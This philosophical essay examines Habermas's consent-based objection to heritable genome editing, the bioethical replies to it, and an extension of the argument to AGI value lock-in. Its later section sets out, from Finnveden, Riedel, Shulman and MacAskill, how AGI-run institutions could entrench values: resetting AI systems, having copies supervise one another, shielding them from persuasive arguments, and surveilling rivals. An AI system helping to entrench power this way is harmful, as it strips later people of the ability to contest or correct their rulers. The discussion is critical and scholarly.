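# The consent of future generations: from germline editing to AI lock-in

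## Habermas's case against editing people who cannot agree to it

Heritable genome editing, also called germline editing, means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person carries the change and can pass it on. Some bioethicists object to it because the people it binds cannot agree to it. Some writers on artificial intelligence object on similar grounds to using advanced AI to make particular values or institutions permanent, which they call lock-in.

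The best-known philosophical statement of the genetic objection is Jürgen Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), first published in German in 2001. Habermas, a German social philosopher, accepts some edits on people who cannot agree to them and rejects others. Most of his argument concerns where he draws the line between them and why.

### Heritable editing and its status in 2026

Doctors already edit the genes of patients. In 2025 a customised set of base-editing molecules, which rewrite single letters of DNA, cured a baby of a potentially lethal genetic disorder, as The Irish Times reported in *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). Such treatment acts on body cells, such as those of the liver or the blood, and the change ends with the patient. Treated patients can still pass their disease-causing mutations to their children, as KSL noted in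 *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*. An edit to an early embryo can reach cells all over the body, including those that later form eggs or sperm. Consent does not neatly separate the two practices, because the baby treated in 2025 could not agree either and adults decided on the child's behalf.

Much of the world tightly restricts embryo editing, especially when it is meant to produce a baby, and only one case is publicly known to have led to births, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that case in 2018. China jailed him and later amended its criminal code to ban implanting edited embryos, BioEdge reported in *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. On July 17, 2026, Japan's parliament passed a law that punishes the same act with up to ten years in prison but leaves basic research legal, according to Jiji Press's *Japan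 Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* (2026). Editing an embryo to make a baby is also illegal in the United States, but companies are preparing for a change. The startup Preventive is exploring other jurisdictions for its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, a reporter told the broadcaster KQED. Another startup, Origin Genomics, hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks, Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*. Laboratory work is also advancing. In June 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) described research in which scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

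The expert panel that called for Japan's law based its argument largely on risk. It feared that unexpected genetic functions might arise and pass to future generations, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. Better techniques could eventually resolve that concern, but Habermas's objection would remain even if every edit worked as planned.

### When a doctor may presume consent

In one case, an embryo has the mutations for Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills in early childhood, and a doctor corrects them. In another, the embryo is healthy, but the parents want a musician in the family and have a specialist edit the embryo for musical talent. The musical edit is hypothetical, since musical ability depends on many genes and on years of practice. Neither child can agree to being edited.

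On Habermas's account, the doctor may go ahead. The doctor treats the embryo as the person it will become, someone able to say yes or no, and asks what that person would answer. This is presumed consent, which means acting on the reasonable assumption that a person whom nobody can ask would agree. The grown child can later confirm or dispute this assumption.

Habermas thinks the assumption is reasonable only when the aim is to avoid evils that are "unquestionably extreme and likely to be rejected by all". People in a free society disagree about what makes a life good, and he expects them to agree only on wanting to avoid such evils. The doctor therefore doesn't need to guess how religious or ambitious the child will be, because dying of Tay-Sachs at the age of four would defeat almost any plan for a life.

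The parents who want a musician cannot make such an assumption. Their daughter may come to love music, and Habermas grants that a child who makes her parents' hopes her own loses no freedom, much as in a family that passes down a trade. But she may not, and her parents cannot know beforehand. He has the same doubt about gifts that seem useful to anyone. A brilliant memory can be a curse to someone who needs to forget, and high intelligence may bring envy or restless ambition. He even says that parents cannot know whether a mild physical handicap might prove an advantage for their child. That remark slightly weakens his own position, because it also weakens the doctor's justification for correcting milder disorders.

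The limit of presumed consent is less clear than these two embryos suggest. In most passages Habermas restricts presumed consent to the prevention of extreme suffering, but in one he counts a stronger immune system and a longer life as goals consistent with medicine. He admits that the boundary between treatment and enhancement is fluid, and he expects the public to argue about it again each time lawmakers propose adding a disorder to the list. He still holds that even treatment before birth must depend on consent that others can at least attribute to the person.

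### Why upbringing differs from a genetic programme

Defenders of parental choice answer that parents already shape their children with tutors, camps and training. They see no obvious reason why a couple who may hire a violin teacher may not also edit their child's genes for musical ability.

Habermas replies that upbringing and genetic editing reach the child in different ways. Parents raise a daughter by talking to her, and they have reasons for their expectations even while she is too young to follow them. Because they address her, their expectations are what Habermas calls "contestable", meaning that she can question, reject or revise them. At fifteen she can tell her parents that the violin was their dream, work out how she came to share it, and give it up. He thinks that this kind of self-examination can overcome even neurotic fixations from childhood. She cannot respond to the edit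 in this way. Habermas describes the genetic programme as "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". Neither she nor her parents can undo it, even if they apologise for it.

Habermas thinks an edited talent differs from a natural one, even though she could leave either unused, because other people chose it for her. She can call them to account for that choice, perhaps for giving her a talent for music when she wanted to be an athlete. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy doubted that this should matter to her standing as a person, since she has no influence over either chance or a designer. Habermas agrees that other people might well treat her as an equal, but he fears the edit would damage her view of herself. Once she knows about it, she may feel that she shares the authorship of her life with someone else.

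Habermas's argument depends on a claim about psychology. It does not assume that genes fix what a person does, although some critics have read it that way, as Pugh (2015) notes in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*. Habermas asks why people should not get used to knowing they were edited and shrug it off, and he concludes only that nobody can rule out the harm in advance. Since nobody has grown up with an edit for talent, there is no direct evidence either way. His case also needs the premise that taking such a risk on someone else's behalf, for no urgent reason, is already wrong.

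Early training is a harder case for the contrast between editing and upbringing. Suppose the parents drill their daughter on the violin from the age of three, before she can accept or refuse. The training may mark her life as permanently as an edit would. Habermas considers similar cases, a tennis champion and a soloist, and accepts the likeness for the sake of argument. He replies to his critics that if early training really is irreversible, it deserves the same reproach, so parents cannot cite it to excuse the edit. This reply is consistent, but it means he can no longer draw a neat line between genes and upbringing. He can still distinguish influences that a person can later answer from those she cannot, but that distinction is not specific to DNA.

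### The designer and the designed

The edit also changes the relationship between the two generations. A child's dependence on her parents ends as she grows up, but she will always owe them her existence. Habermas thinks this one-way debt is harmless because it determines only that she exists, not what she is like. Someone who designs her musical talent determines part of what she is like, and she can never do the same to them.

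Habermas believes that modern law and morality cannot accommodate this kind of relationship. They treat people as equals, which he thinks presupposes that any relation of dependence could in principle be different. Real societies are full of oppression and exploitation, but people can be outraged at these because they know things could be different. He therefore holds that "No dependence on another person must be irreversible", meaning that irreversible dependence is never permissible.

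Taken alone, the rule would also forbid curing Tay-Sachs, which Habermas does not want, because the child whom the doctor saved cannot change places with the doctor either. The musical edit differs because nobody can presume that the daughter would agree to it. Drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, Habermas also suggests that people can see themselves as free partly because their lives begin in something that nobody arranged. Pugh objects that this argument has a similar problem, since correcting the Tay-Sachs mutations takes chance out of a child's beginnings just as the musical edit does. Habermas's case is therefore strongest where it rests on presumed consent, which distinguishes the two edits when the appeal to chance does not.

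Habermas rejects the idea that a democratic vote could repair the inequality by making the decision society's rather than the parents'. He argues that a law committing everyone to genetic goals beyond the prevention of agreed evils would invade citizens' private freedom. If the law merely permitted parents to choose, they would still be responsible for the choice, and their daughter would be no less bound by it.

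He also quotes a starker warning from Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of technology. Jonas writes that genetic engineering gives people living today power over defenceless people still to come, and that the other side of this power is "the future bondage of the living to the dead". Habermas takes the warning seriously but thinks the debate around it is too abstract. He observes that nobody is redesigning the species according to a plan, and that in a liberal society individual parents would make the choices in a market. His own argument therefore concerns one designer and one child, and it would apply even to a change that the child could not pass on. Jonas's warning also covers later generations. An edited daughter can at least demand an explanation from her parents, but great-grandchildren who inherited the edit could not ask the people who chose it, because those people would be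 dead.

### Four conditions, and the case of an edit that can be undone

Habermas discussed his argument at a colloquium that Nagel led together with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, and he answered objections in a postscript of January 2002. Dworkin had challenged him by varying four conditions that, as Habermas acknowledges, his thought experiment had tacitly assumed:

- Someone other than the affected person made the change.
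- The affected person knows about it.
- She remains the same person, with some features altered, so that she can look back on the change and judge it.
- She rejects it and refuses to treat the new trait as part of herself.

A daughter who knows about her musical edit and resents it meets all four conditions. A child saved by the Tay-Sachs edit may know about it and remain herself, but nobody expects her to reject it.

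If the parents of the musical child keep the edit secret, she feels no conflict, but Habermas denies that this makes the edit acceptable. The parents would also be deceiving her about an important fact of her life.

Suppose instead that the intervention determines who she is. Habermas discusses the choice of a child's sex. He thinks a boy cannot seriously complain that he would rather have been a girl, because he has no earlier, neutral self from which to make the comparison. (The puzzle is close to the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying that an act wrongs people who would never have existed without it.) For the same reason, she could not complain against parents who had designed her entirely. Habermas answers that other people could still complain on her behalf.

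Or suppose that the daughter is delighted with her talent. She has no grievance, but her parents acted before they could know that, and on Habermas's view they were not entitled to take the chance. Secrecy, a change of identity or a happy outcome may each remove the quarrel between parents and child, but the parents still lacked permission when they ordered the edit.

Habermas concedes that his argument "becomes irrelevant" if the affected person could painlessly revoke the edit, or if she had chosen it herself, which he compares to cosmetic surgery. He finds this concession useful because it shows that he does not regard the human genome as sacred or its natural state as a boundary that nobody may cross. He objects that a designer irrevocably helps shape another person's life without being able to presume her consent. In the opening essay of the same book, however, he suggests that even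 an adult who corrects her own genome raises questions about how humanity understands itself. His concession does not resolve this broader unease.

When Habermas wrote, a painless way to undo an edit existed only in a thought experiment. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026) reports an argument by the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan that emerging molecular ways to reverse edits fundamentally challenge the long-standing ethical prohibition on heritable editing. Whether such a mechanism would satisfy Habermas depends on who controls it and how much it undoes. If parents who had edited their daughter for musical talent controlled it, she would be as dependent on them as before. If she controlled it, she could remove the talent at sixteen, but her parents and teachers would already have treated her as a musician throughout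 her childhood. Any children she had before reversing the edit could inherit it, and they would need a way to undo it too.

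## Why many bioethicists reject the consent objection

In public debate the objection often takes a simpler form than the one Habermas gave it. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, contributed to *Experts debate: Are we playing with fire when we edit human genes?* under the heading "Future generations can't give consent". Many bioethicists reply that requiring such consent would forbid far too much. Some of their replies also count against Habermas, but others do not affect his argument, because he never asked for an embryo's actual consent.

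### Nobody consents to their genes, birth or schooling

The Harvard geneticist George Church replied to the consent objection in *Compelling Reasons for Repairing Human Germlines* (New England Journal of Medicine, November 2017). He wrote that people already pass on improvements such as education, homes and the extinction of pathogens through vaccination, "generally without consulting future grandchildren" (quoted in BioEdge's *NEJM debates repairing human germlines*). The philosopher Søren Holm adds that parents also shape their descendants' lives when they choose a country to live in.

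Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, reports Holm's argument and explains why the consent requirement fails. Consent gives permission for something that would otherwise wrong a person, so it has to come first. A theft does not become a loan because the owner is later pleased that his property was taken. Likewise, a daughter who approves of her edit at twenty is not consenting to it, and before the edit there was nobody to ask. Gunderson concludes that the right to refuse treatment belongs only to people who are in some sense able to consent, so doctors do not wrong a small child by treating her without her consent.

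Gunderson also rejects the fallback of asking what a future person would have agreed to. That question makes sense for an unconscious patient in an emergency ward, since most people want doctors to save their lives. He thinks it makes no sense for future people, because nobody knows what their culture and technology will lead them to value. This is a serious difficulty for descendants several generations away, but much less so for a child due next year, who will grow up in a society much like her parents' and would almost certainly not choose to have Tay-Sachs.

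Habermas can accept most of this. He relies on presumed consent, and Church's examples are consistent with his view. A granddaughter can challenge what she was taught, and anyone may presume that she would rather not catch smallpox.

Nagel and McCarthy doubt that a designer is any worse than chance, which is a harder version of the reply. In his postscript, Habermas concedes that the designer violates no existing person's rights, takes nothing from the daughter that others receive, and forces her to do nothing. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher points to test-tube babies as evidence that society could accept edited people as equals, and Habermas does not dispute this. He fears damage to the daughter's view of herself. He argues that this matters for equality because people can make full use of equal rights only if they regard themselves as solely responsible for their own lives.

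This answer shows that Habermas does not confuse an edit with discrimination, but it does not show that the harm is likely. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that examines ethical questions in medicine and biology, objected in *Genome editing and human reproduction* (2018) that his view gives the genome so large a role in a person's identity that it borders on genetic determinism. The council noted that training or a moral upbringing may affect a child just as much. In *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, McConnell (2010) groups Habermas with the writer C. S. Lewis and the theologian Paul Ramsey, and argues that their objections appeal to many people but fail. Nagel and McCarthy have the better case on the psychology unless evidence of the harm appears. Habermas still has a narrower point, that the daughter can demand reasons from a designer but not from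 chance.

Actual consent does matter in long-term follow-up, which Church's reply does not address. In the same issue of the journal, the philosopher Bryan Cwik argued that trials of heritable editing would have to monitor the edited children, their children and their grandchildren, because some effects might appear only after two or three generations. Those descendants will be alive when researchers ask for their blood samples and medical records, and they will be able to refuse. Some may not know about the editing. If they refuse, a trial could lose its safety data decades after the parents agreed to take part.

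### Leaving a genome alone is also a choice

Church also argued that doing nothing for fear of unknown risks is itself risky. If a couple know that their embryo has the mutations for Tay-Sachs and turn down a safe correction, they too have made a major decision about their child without her consent.

Habermas had already observed that once parents can edit their children's genomes, every person can regard her genome as the result of "a criticizable action or omission", whether or not anyone edited it. The Nuffield Council quotes this passage to support its view that people are responsible for conscious omissions as well as acts.

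The best answer is that the two kinds of choice still differ. Habermas holds that people have a duty to protect others from harm and to improve the conditions of their lives, but may not decide, based on their own ideas of a good life, which opportunities someone else will have. On this view, parents need to justify withholding a cure but not withholding a gift for music. The Nuffield Council finds a further difference where a procedure carries risk or involves someone else's body. For instance, nobody may force a prospective mother to undergo treatment, even if her child would benefit.

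The appeal to omissions therefore succeeds where the disease is grave and the edit is safe, because anyone who objects to the edit must also defend not editing. The appeal is much weaker for enhancement. It also places a burden on parents that Habermas predicted. Each time lawmakers permit another treatment, parents who refuse it on principle may face accusations of neglect, and perhaps their own child's resentment. The Nuffield Council describes similar pressure around prenatal screening for Down's syndrome, where parents may feel that others expect them to take the test and to end an affected pregnancy. As long as the law forbids implanting edited embryos, the choice is the legislature's, and parents are hardly to blame for it.

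### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, set out the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* with a case that the Nuffield Council retells. A young girl wants to have a baby now, although the child would have a poor quality of life. Her friends urge her to wait for the child's sake. But if she waits, a different egg and sperm will meet, and she will have a different child. The baby she could have now would have a life worth living and would otherwise never exist. If an act can wrong a child only by making that child worse off, she wrongs nobody by going ahead. Most people still feel that she has a reason to wait.

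The problem does not affect every use of genetic technology in the same way:

- **Editing an existing embryo.** If a doctor corrects a few letters of DNA and implants the embryo, the child who is born is, on the usual view, the one who would otherwise have had the disease. She has gained or lost by the edit.
- **Choosing between embryos.** If the clinic tests several embryos and implants a healthy one, a different child is born. Nobody has been cured.
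- **Acting before fertilisation.** An edit to the cells that produce sperm will probably change which sperm reaches the egg, and so who is born.

Even in the simplest of these cases, the decision to seek an edit can change which child is born. A couple who would otherwise have conceived at home may turn to IVF so that a doctor can edit the embryo. They will then conceive at a different time, from a different egg and sperm, and have a different child, although the edit itself does not change the embryo's identity. Philosophers have had the same dispute over two ways of avoiding inherited mitochondrial disease, a group of disorders in the cell's energy supply. Wrigley, Wilkinson and Appleby prefer moving the parents' DNA after fertilisation to moving the mother's DNA before it, citing non-identity, but Rulli rejects their argument.

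The non-identity problem does not apply to Habermas's main example, because the daughter edited to be musical is the same person with one feature altered. For edits that determine who someone is, Habermas answered that other people could complain on that person's behalf. Their complaint may well be sound, but it can no longer be based on consent, because no child has lost the life she would otherwise have led.

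The Nuffield Council tries to account for the child's interests in another way. It argues that before conception, parents have in mind a "future child" who stands for many possible children, and that each decision they make narrows the range. They are responsible for bringing about one outcome when they could have brought about another, even if a different child would have lived in each. This explains why the young girl's decision matters by comparing outcomes rather than by identifying someone she harmed. David Boonin doesn't think the puzzle needs such a solution. In a book-length study that the council cites, he accepts that neither of the girl's choices is wrong.

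The non-identity argument is strongest against complaints on behalf of distant descendants. An edited daughter may meet a different partner and have different children than she would have had without the edit. Her great-grandchildren may therefore owe their existence to the edit, in which case they cannot say that it left them worse off. This complicates Jonas's warning about the bondage of the living to the dead, but it does not entitle anyone to burden future generations.

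### Health, memory and other general goods

Birnbacher and others argue that some edits would widen a child's options whatever she later wants. They see no plausible reason why anyone would later object to having been given a better memory or a stronger body. The philosopher Fritz Allhoff turned this idea into a test, which allows an edit only if all future people could be expected to rationally agree to it. The test would exclude edits for height or blue eyes, according to the magazine Reason.

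Habermas accepts part of the argument. He grants that the danger of fixing a child's identity falls as one moves from hair colour through temperament and musical talent to general capacities such as strength, intelligence and memory. But he denies that it disappears, and his doubts about a brilliant memory and high intelligence apply here too. Gunderson uses the same examples against Allhoff, arguing that for any supposedly universal good, one can imagine a person whose values would lead her to reject it.

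However, presumed consent should not fail just because we can imagine one person objecting. Somebody might value almost any disorder, and Habermas says that even bodily health does not have the same value in every life, so that standard would block much of the medicine he wants to allow. A more workable test would be based on how likely and how serious regret would be, and how far the benefit depends on the child's plans or surroundings. Resistance to a deadly infection does well on this test, but intelligence does less well because part of its advantage may lie in outdoing other people. Birnbacher's reply therefore works for some general goods but not all. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics urges caution in predicting which ones, since one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria but may be no advantage to someone living in London.

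### What the Nuffield Council put in place of consent

In July 2018 the council concluded that heritable editing could be ethically acceptable if it satisfied two principles. Under the principle of welfare, a clinic may use edited embryos, eggs or sperm only if the procedure is intended to secure, and is consistent with, the welfare of the person who may be born. Under the principle of social justice and solidarity, editing must not create or worsen social division, or marginalise or disadvantage any group. The council also wanted a broad public debate before anyone changed the law.

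Neither principle depends on whether the future person would agree, but a similar question arises in the council's account of welfare. Parents have to weigh their child's interests without knowing how she will value the possible results, and the edit may affect how she values them. Her later contentment is therefore imperfect evidence that they chose well. The council also rules out choices that "might give the future person reasonable grounds to reprove their parents". This is close to Habermas's concern, but the council requires the complaint to be reasonable and treats it as one part of her welfare.

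In the case of the musical daughter, the council could in theory accept an edit for musical talent that Habermas would forbid, because it understands welfare as more than good health and finds no reason in principle to exclude parental preferences that go beyond avoiding disease. The weight of her parents' expectations would count against the edit as a possible harm to investigate, rather than as a breach of her freedom. In practice, the council thought that doctors could reliably secure few complex traits, and it found it hard to foresee acceptable uses other than avoiding genetic disease or lowering the risk of it.

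That openness in principle set the report apart. A year earlier, the US National Academies had wanted to restrict any clinical trials to genes that clearly cause or predispose to severe disease or disability, according to the survey of expert statements in *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* (Gyngell, Bowman-Smart and Savulescu, 2019). Gyngell and colleagues support the council's approach but think it too timid. They see an implicit asymmetry between its principles and would strengthen them. They also argue that many edits, including some that go beyond treating disease, would be "moral imperatives".

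Their conclusion is plausible for a safe edit that spares a child a lethal illness when the parents have no other way to have a healthy child of their own. It is harder to defend when the benefit is less certain, because Habermas and the council give reasons to doubt that we can predict what will help a person. A duty to edit would also increase the pressure on parents who refuse.

Marcy Darnovsky, then executive director of the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that opposes heritable editing, attacked the report from the other side. She objected that the council had recognised the danger of greater inequality but would still let editing go ahead. On paper, the principle of justice and solidarity meets her objection, because it prohibits edits that worsen division. Her criticism is stronger as a doubt about enforcement, because a regulator approves one family's request at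 a time, and the division she fears would come from thousands of requests that might each look harmless.

### Genomic liberty and its limits

A 2025 defence of parental choice is based on the limits of state power. Under its principle of genomic liberty, most uses of heritable editing are not abhorrent enough to justify a state using force to prevent them, given the moral harm of interfering in reproduction. Parents would have a strong right to edit and an equally strong right not to.

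The principle does not protect edits that remove a core aspect of human nature. Critics have tested this exception with the examples of soldiers bred without fear and organ donors bred without consciousness. The principle doesn't call for a ban on such edits, which some readers find incoherent because they think any use bad enough to fall outside a basic liberty should be prohibited. Another hard case is a blind couple who want a blind child. Defenders distinguish the couple's choice from blinding a living child, whose mind has already developed in a sighted body. Opponents reply that the child could feel equally betrayed by either act.

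Even if the principle is right, it only stops the state from interfering with parents or punishing them for the edit. Habermas's question is whether they could justify the edit to their daughter.

### Duties that do not need consent

The replies defeat the demand for actual consent, but several duties remain. Parents and doctors must still consider the welfare of the child they expect, which they can do without her consent. Some writers also try to preserve the freedom that consent normally protects. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, held that children have "rights in trust", which adults must keep safe until the children are old enough to use them. Gregg, of the University of Texas at Austin, similarly treats future people's power to make their own decisions as something the present generation holds in trust.

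Such a duty cannot require parents to keep every option open, because any upbringing closes some. Disability scholars also point out that increasing one kind of openness may reduce another. Gunderson's alternative is more definite. He would protect moral agency, the capacity to notice what matters morally, to feel sympathy and to act on reasons. An edit could strengthen this capacity by helping someone control violent urges, or weaken it by deadening empathy. This standard would also count against editing a child to be unfeeling, a harm that consent would miss because she might be happy with the result.

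Keeping edits reversible is a further duty, though it gives less protection than it seems to. The Nuffield Council expects that if an edit proved harmful after a generation or two, later parents could probably reverse or rewrite it in their own children with better technology. That would limit the damage to the family line, but it would not help people who already carry the edit, and the later parents would again be editing an embryo that could not consent.

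## The same argument against locking in values with AI

Future generations cannot consent to heritable editing, and the same objection may also apply to locking in values with artificial intelligence. Some writers on AI worry about a decision that would bind everyone at once and that no later generation could reverse. By contrast, a family that inherits a harmful edit may one day be able to reverse it in its own children.

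### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed account of lock-in. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. The paper defines lock-in as an event that leaves a much smaller set of realistic outcomes for some important feature of the long-term future. Human extinction would be one example. In value lock-in, the feature is the values of whoever has power. Powerful people or institutions might have adopted many different values before the event, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

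The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as a point after which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it is often hard to say who could change what, for example when designers have built the people or machines in charge to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own definition has the drawback of covering both a ruler who rashly makes his current opinions permanent and a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, although it remains willing to. Such a society need not force anything on its descendants, so an objection based on consent applies only to a narrower kind of lock-in, in which later people cannot effectively refuse.

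### How AGI could make values permanent

Regimes that wanted to last for ever have so far failed because their leaders died, their soldiers changed sides or their neighbours invaded. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these causes of change. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and their argument does not depend on AI being more intelligent than that.

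An institution would first have to preserve its values exactly. Writing does this poorly. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology raises, because they did not record enough of their views. With AGI, an institution could store a whole artificial mind that had studied its founders' values in detail, and consult it about new cases. Computers can also correct copying errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of corruption, independently of the others. The majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. If the institution also spread its copies around the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

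The institution would then need staff who stayed loyal to those values. Human staff have aims of their own, and many governments have fallen because the army joined a coup or let one happen. AI systems could do all the work instead if their designers could give them the right goals, but this problem, known as the alignment problem, remains unsolved. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with no serious rivals would need to solve only a fairly easy version of it, because its AI would not have to be superhuman, fast or cheap.

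Even loyal systems' values might change as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put difficult decisions to a majority vote of many copies. If some argument tended to change the systems' values, the institution could keep them from encountering it. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophical inquiry altogether, so that even an incoherent set of values might survive.

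The last requirement is enough power to stop rivals. An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It could then watch people closely enough to prevent them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a competing power or escaping into space.

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storage and power than about loyal staff. They think an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, partly because a society that gave up growth and new technology could more easily keep its values fixed. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is, and they acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals its founders could not later change.

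The philosopher William MacAskill is more willing to estimate the chances, and in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he calls it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will shape the very long-term future in this way. He imagines a country or alliance that dominates the world after the invention of AGI and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, builds military and police robots that obey it, and stores copies of the AGI in many places. As newer systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they are still loyal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

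Such a government would not have to secure itself permanently from the start. If it were safe for ten years, it could use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Past rulers had the same incentive to extend their power and still lost it, so his estimate depends heavily on AGI removing the old causes of failure.

A commitment could also trap those who make it. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that two countries could build their automated armies to obey a treaty, and that the treaty might then persist even if both came to regret it. Unlike the governments that signed it, citizens born a century later would never have agreed to it.

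### Lewis on breeding and education

The link between lock-in and heredity is much older than AGI. In the third lecture of *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argues that what people call humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others. One of his examples is contraception, which a generation can use for selective breeding, making its descendants into what it prefers "without their concurring voice". He treats "eugenics and scientific education" as two parts of a single power. If any age fully acquired that power, everyone born later would be subject to its choices. They might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have decided how they were to use them.

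Lewis says he is concerned about the power of earlier generations over later ones, not about bad people misusing science. Public ownership or a world state would change who held that power but would not remove it. He imagines one dominant age that throws off its ancestors' traditions and then fixes the character of all its descendants.

Lewis also explains why earlier educators never achieved this. Plato, Locke and others had elaborate plans for children, and he is thankful that real mothers, nurses and children were obstinate enough to defeat them. Nearly sixty years later, Habermas made the similar point that children can contest their upbringing.

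Lewis also objects that the people he calls "Conditioners" would stand outside morality and manufacture a conscience for everyone else, whereas traditional teachers passed on moral standards they believed applied to themselves too. This objection, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since criticised, does not concern consent. It would not apply to founders who sincerely believed in the constitution they locked in, but Lewis's point about power still would.

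MacAskill again considers breeding and education together. He expects that most minds people create after AGI will be artificial, and that their designers will choose their preferences. He thinks that, with enough technology, parents could probably choose their biological children's preferences too. Heritable editing might then be one way to lock in values.

### Value lock-in in the debate on genome editing

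Bioethicists have also borrowed from the debate on lock-in. In *Anticipatory gaps challenge the public governance of heritable human genome editing*, Rueda, Segers and colleagues (2024) point out that governments consult today's public about a technology that will mostly affect people not yet born. Those people may judge it differently, partly because technology itself changes moral views. The contraceptive pill changed sexual morality by separating sex from reproduction, and IVF provoked rejection at first but later became normal.

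Rueda and colleagues take no side on whether to allow heritable editing. They recommend that governments revise their rules periodically, for instance by giving laws expiry dates, so that a temporary moratorium does not turn into a permanent ban. They also warn of "technological lock-in", in which a technology becomes harder to give up as more people adopt it, as happened with petrol cars and might happen with editing.

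The term "value lock-in" is taken from Danaher's (2024) blog post *Mind the anticipatory gap*, not from the paper Danaher co-wrote. Danaher credits the term to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* and warns that influential early groups could leave society "prematurely stuck in a new moral paradigm". This lock-in would be much weaker than one enforced by AGI, because habit and social pressure would hold the new morality in place, and a later generation could still reject it, as earlier generations rejected slavery. The history of moral change also matters to the AI case, because if moral views can change so much within a few generations, founders can hardly presume to know what people will accept in a thousand years.

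### The consent argument, step by step

The following version of the argument is a reconstruction. Its first three premises adapt Habermas, and the fourth comes from the writers on lock-in. Habermas did not write about AI lock-in, and the warnings from Finnveden and colleagues and from MacAskill are not based on his argument.

1. One generation may settle how later people will live, without asking them, only if it can reasonably presume their consent or if they will be able to contest what it has settled.
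2. It can presume their consent only to the prevention of extreme evils that almost everyone would reject. A full set of values goes far beyond this.
3. Inherited culture is acceptable because later people can contest it.
4. An institution run by AGI could enforce a set of values so effectively that later people could no longer contest them.
5. Therefore, one generation may not use AGI to lock in a full set of values in this way.

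The central step is from the third premise to the fourth. Habermas writes that in complex societies a culture can sustain itself only by convincing later generations, "who can also say no". He adds that "nature reserves" for cultures are neither possible nor desirable. AGI might make such reserves possible.

Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could preserve goals such as reverence for a particular religion. Until now, every religion has had to win over each new generation, and some children have always left. Suppose an AGI enforces a constitution that requires this reverence, and a woman born three hundred years later concludes that the religion is false. She may still be able to argue with her neighbours, but no vote, strike or mutiny will change the law, because the systems that enforce it do not depend on anyone's cooperation. Habermas excused the culture that people pass on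 to later generations because those generations could reject it, and that excuse no longer holds in her case.

The daughter whose parents edited her for musical talent cannot argue with her genes, but this woman could discuss the constitution with the AGI for as long as she liked. However good her arguments were, the AGI would go on enforcing the same rules. Discussion alone is not enough for Habermas, who thinks that people must also be able to free themselves from expectations they reject. The woman is also better off than the daughter because she can reject the religion in her own mind and still regard her beliefs as entirely her own, so Habermas's fear about damage to a person's view of herself has less force here.

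She would lose that advantage if the rulers had also designed her preferences. MacAskill thinks that a dictator after AGI would probably not need to watch a resentful population, because he could rule over people designed to support him. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that religious believers might one day use neuroscience to make their own convictions almost unshakeable, and then alter their children's. Polls in such a society might show unanimous approval, but it would come too late to count as permission, just as a daughter's delight in her edited talent does. It would also be poor evidence that the arrangement was good, because the designers had produced it.

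The first premise is the easiest to dispute, because it extends a rule about one designer and one child to whole generations. Habermas gives it some support, since he accepted that irreversible early training would be open to the same criticism as a genetic edit, so his rule is not limited to DNA. But the edited daughter knows whose plan she is living with, whereas a constitution may be the work of millions of people who never thought about any particular descendant. A critic could say that such a constitution is more like an inherited circumstance than one person's control over another.

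The second premise allows some kinds of lock-in. A permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation might be like correcting Tay-Sachs, since founders could reasonably presume that almost everyone would want it. The fourth premise depends on the case for AI staff that never drift, which Finnveden and colleagues consider the less certain part of their argument.

### Why the objection also covers good values

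Writers on lock-in more often object that today's values may be mistaken. Finnveden and colleagues say that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. In a passage from his 2022 book quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill wants humanity to make as much moral progress as possible before any lock-in. His ideal is a "long reflection", in which a society safe from disaster spends many centuries debating what a good life is. He also suspects that moral progress may depend on new generations forming their own views. If so, designing children to share their parents' morals could end it.

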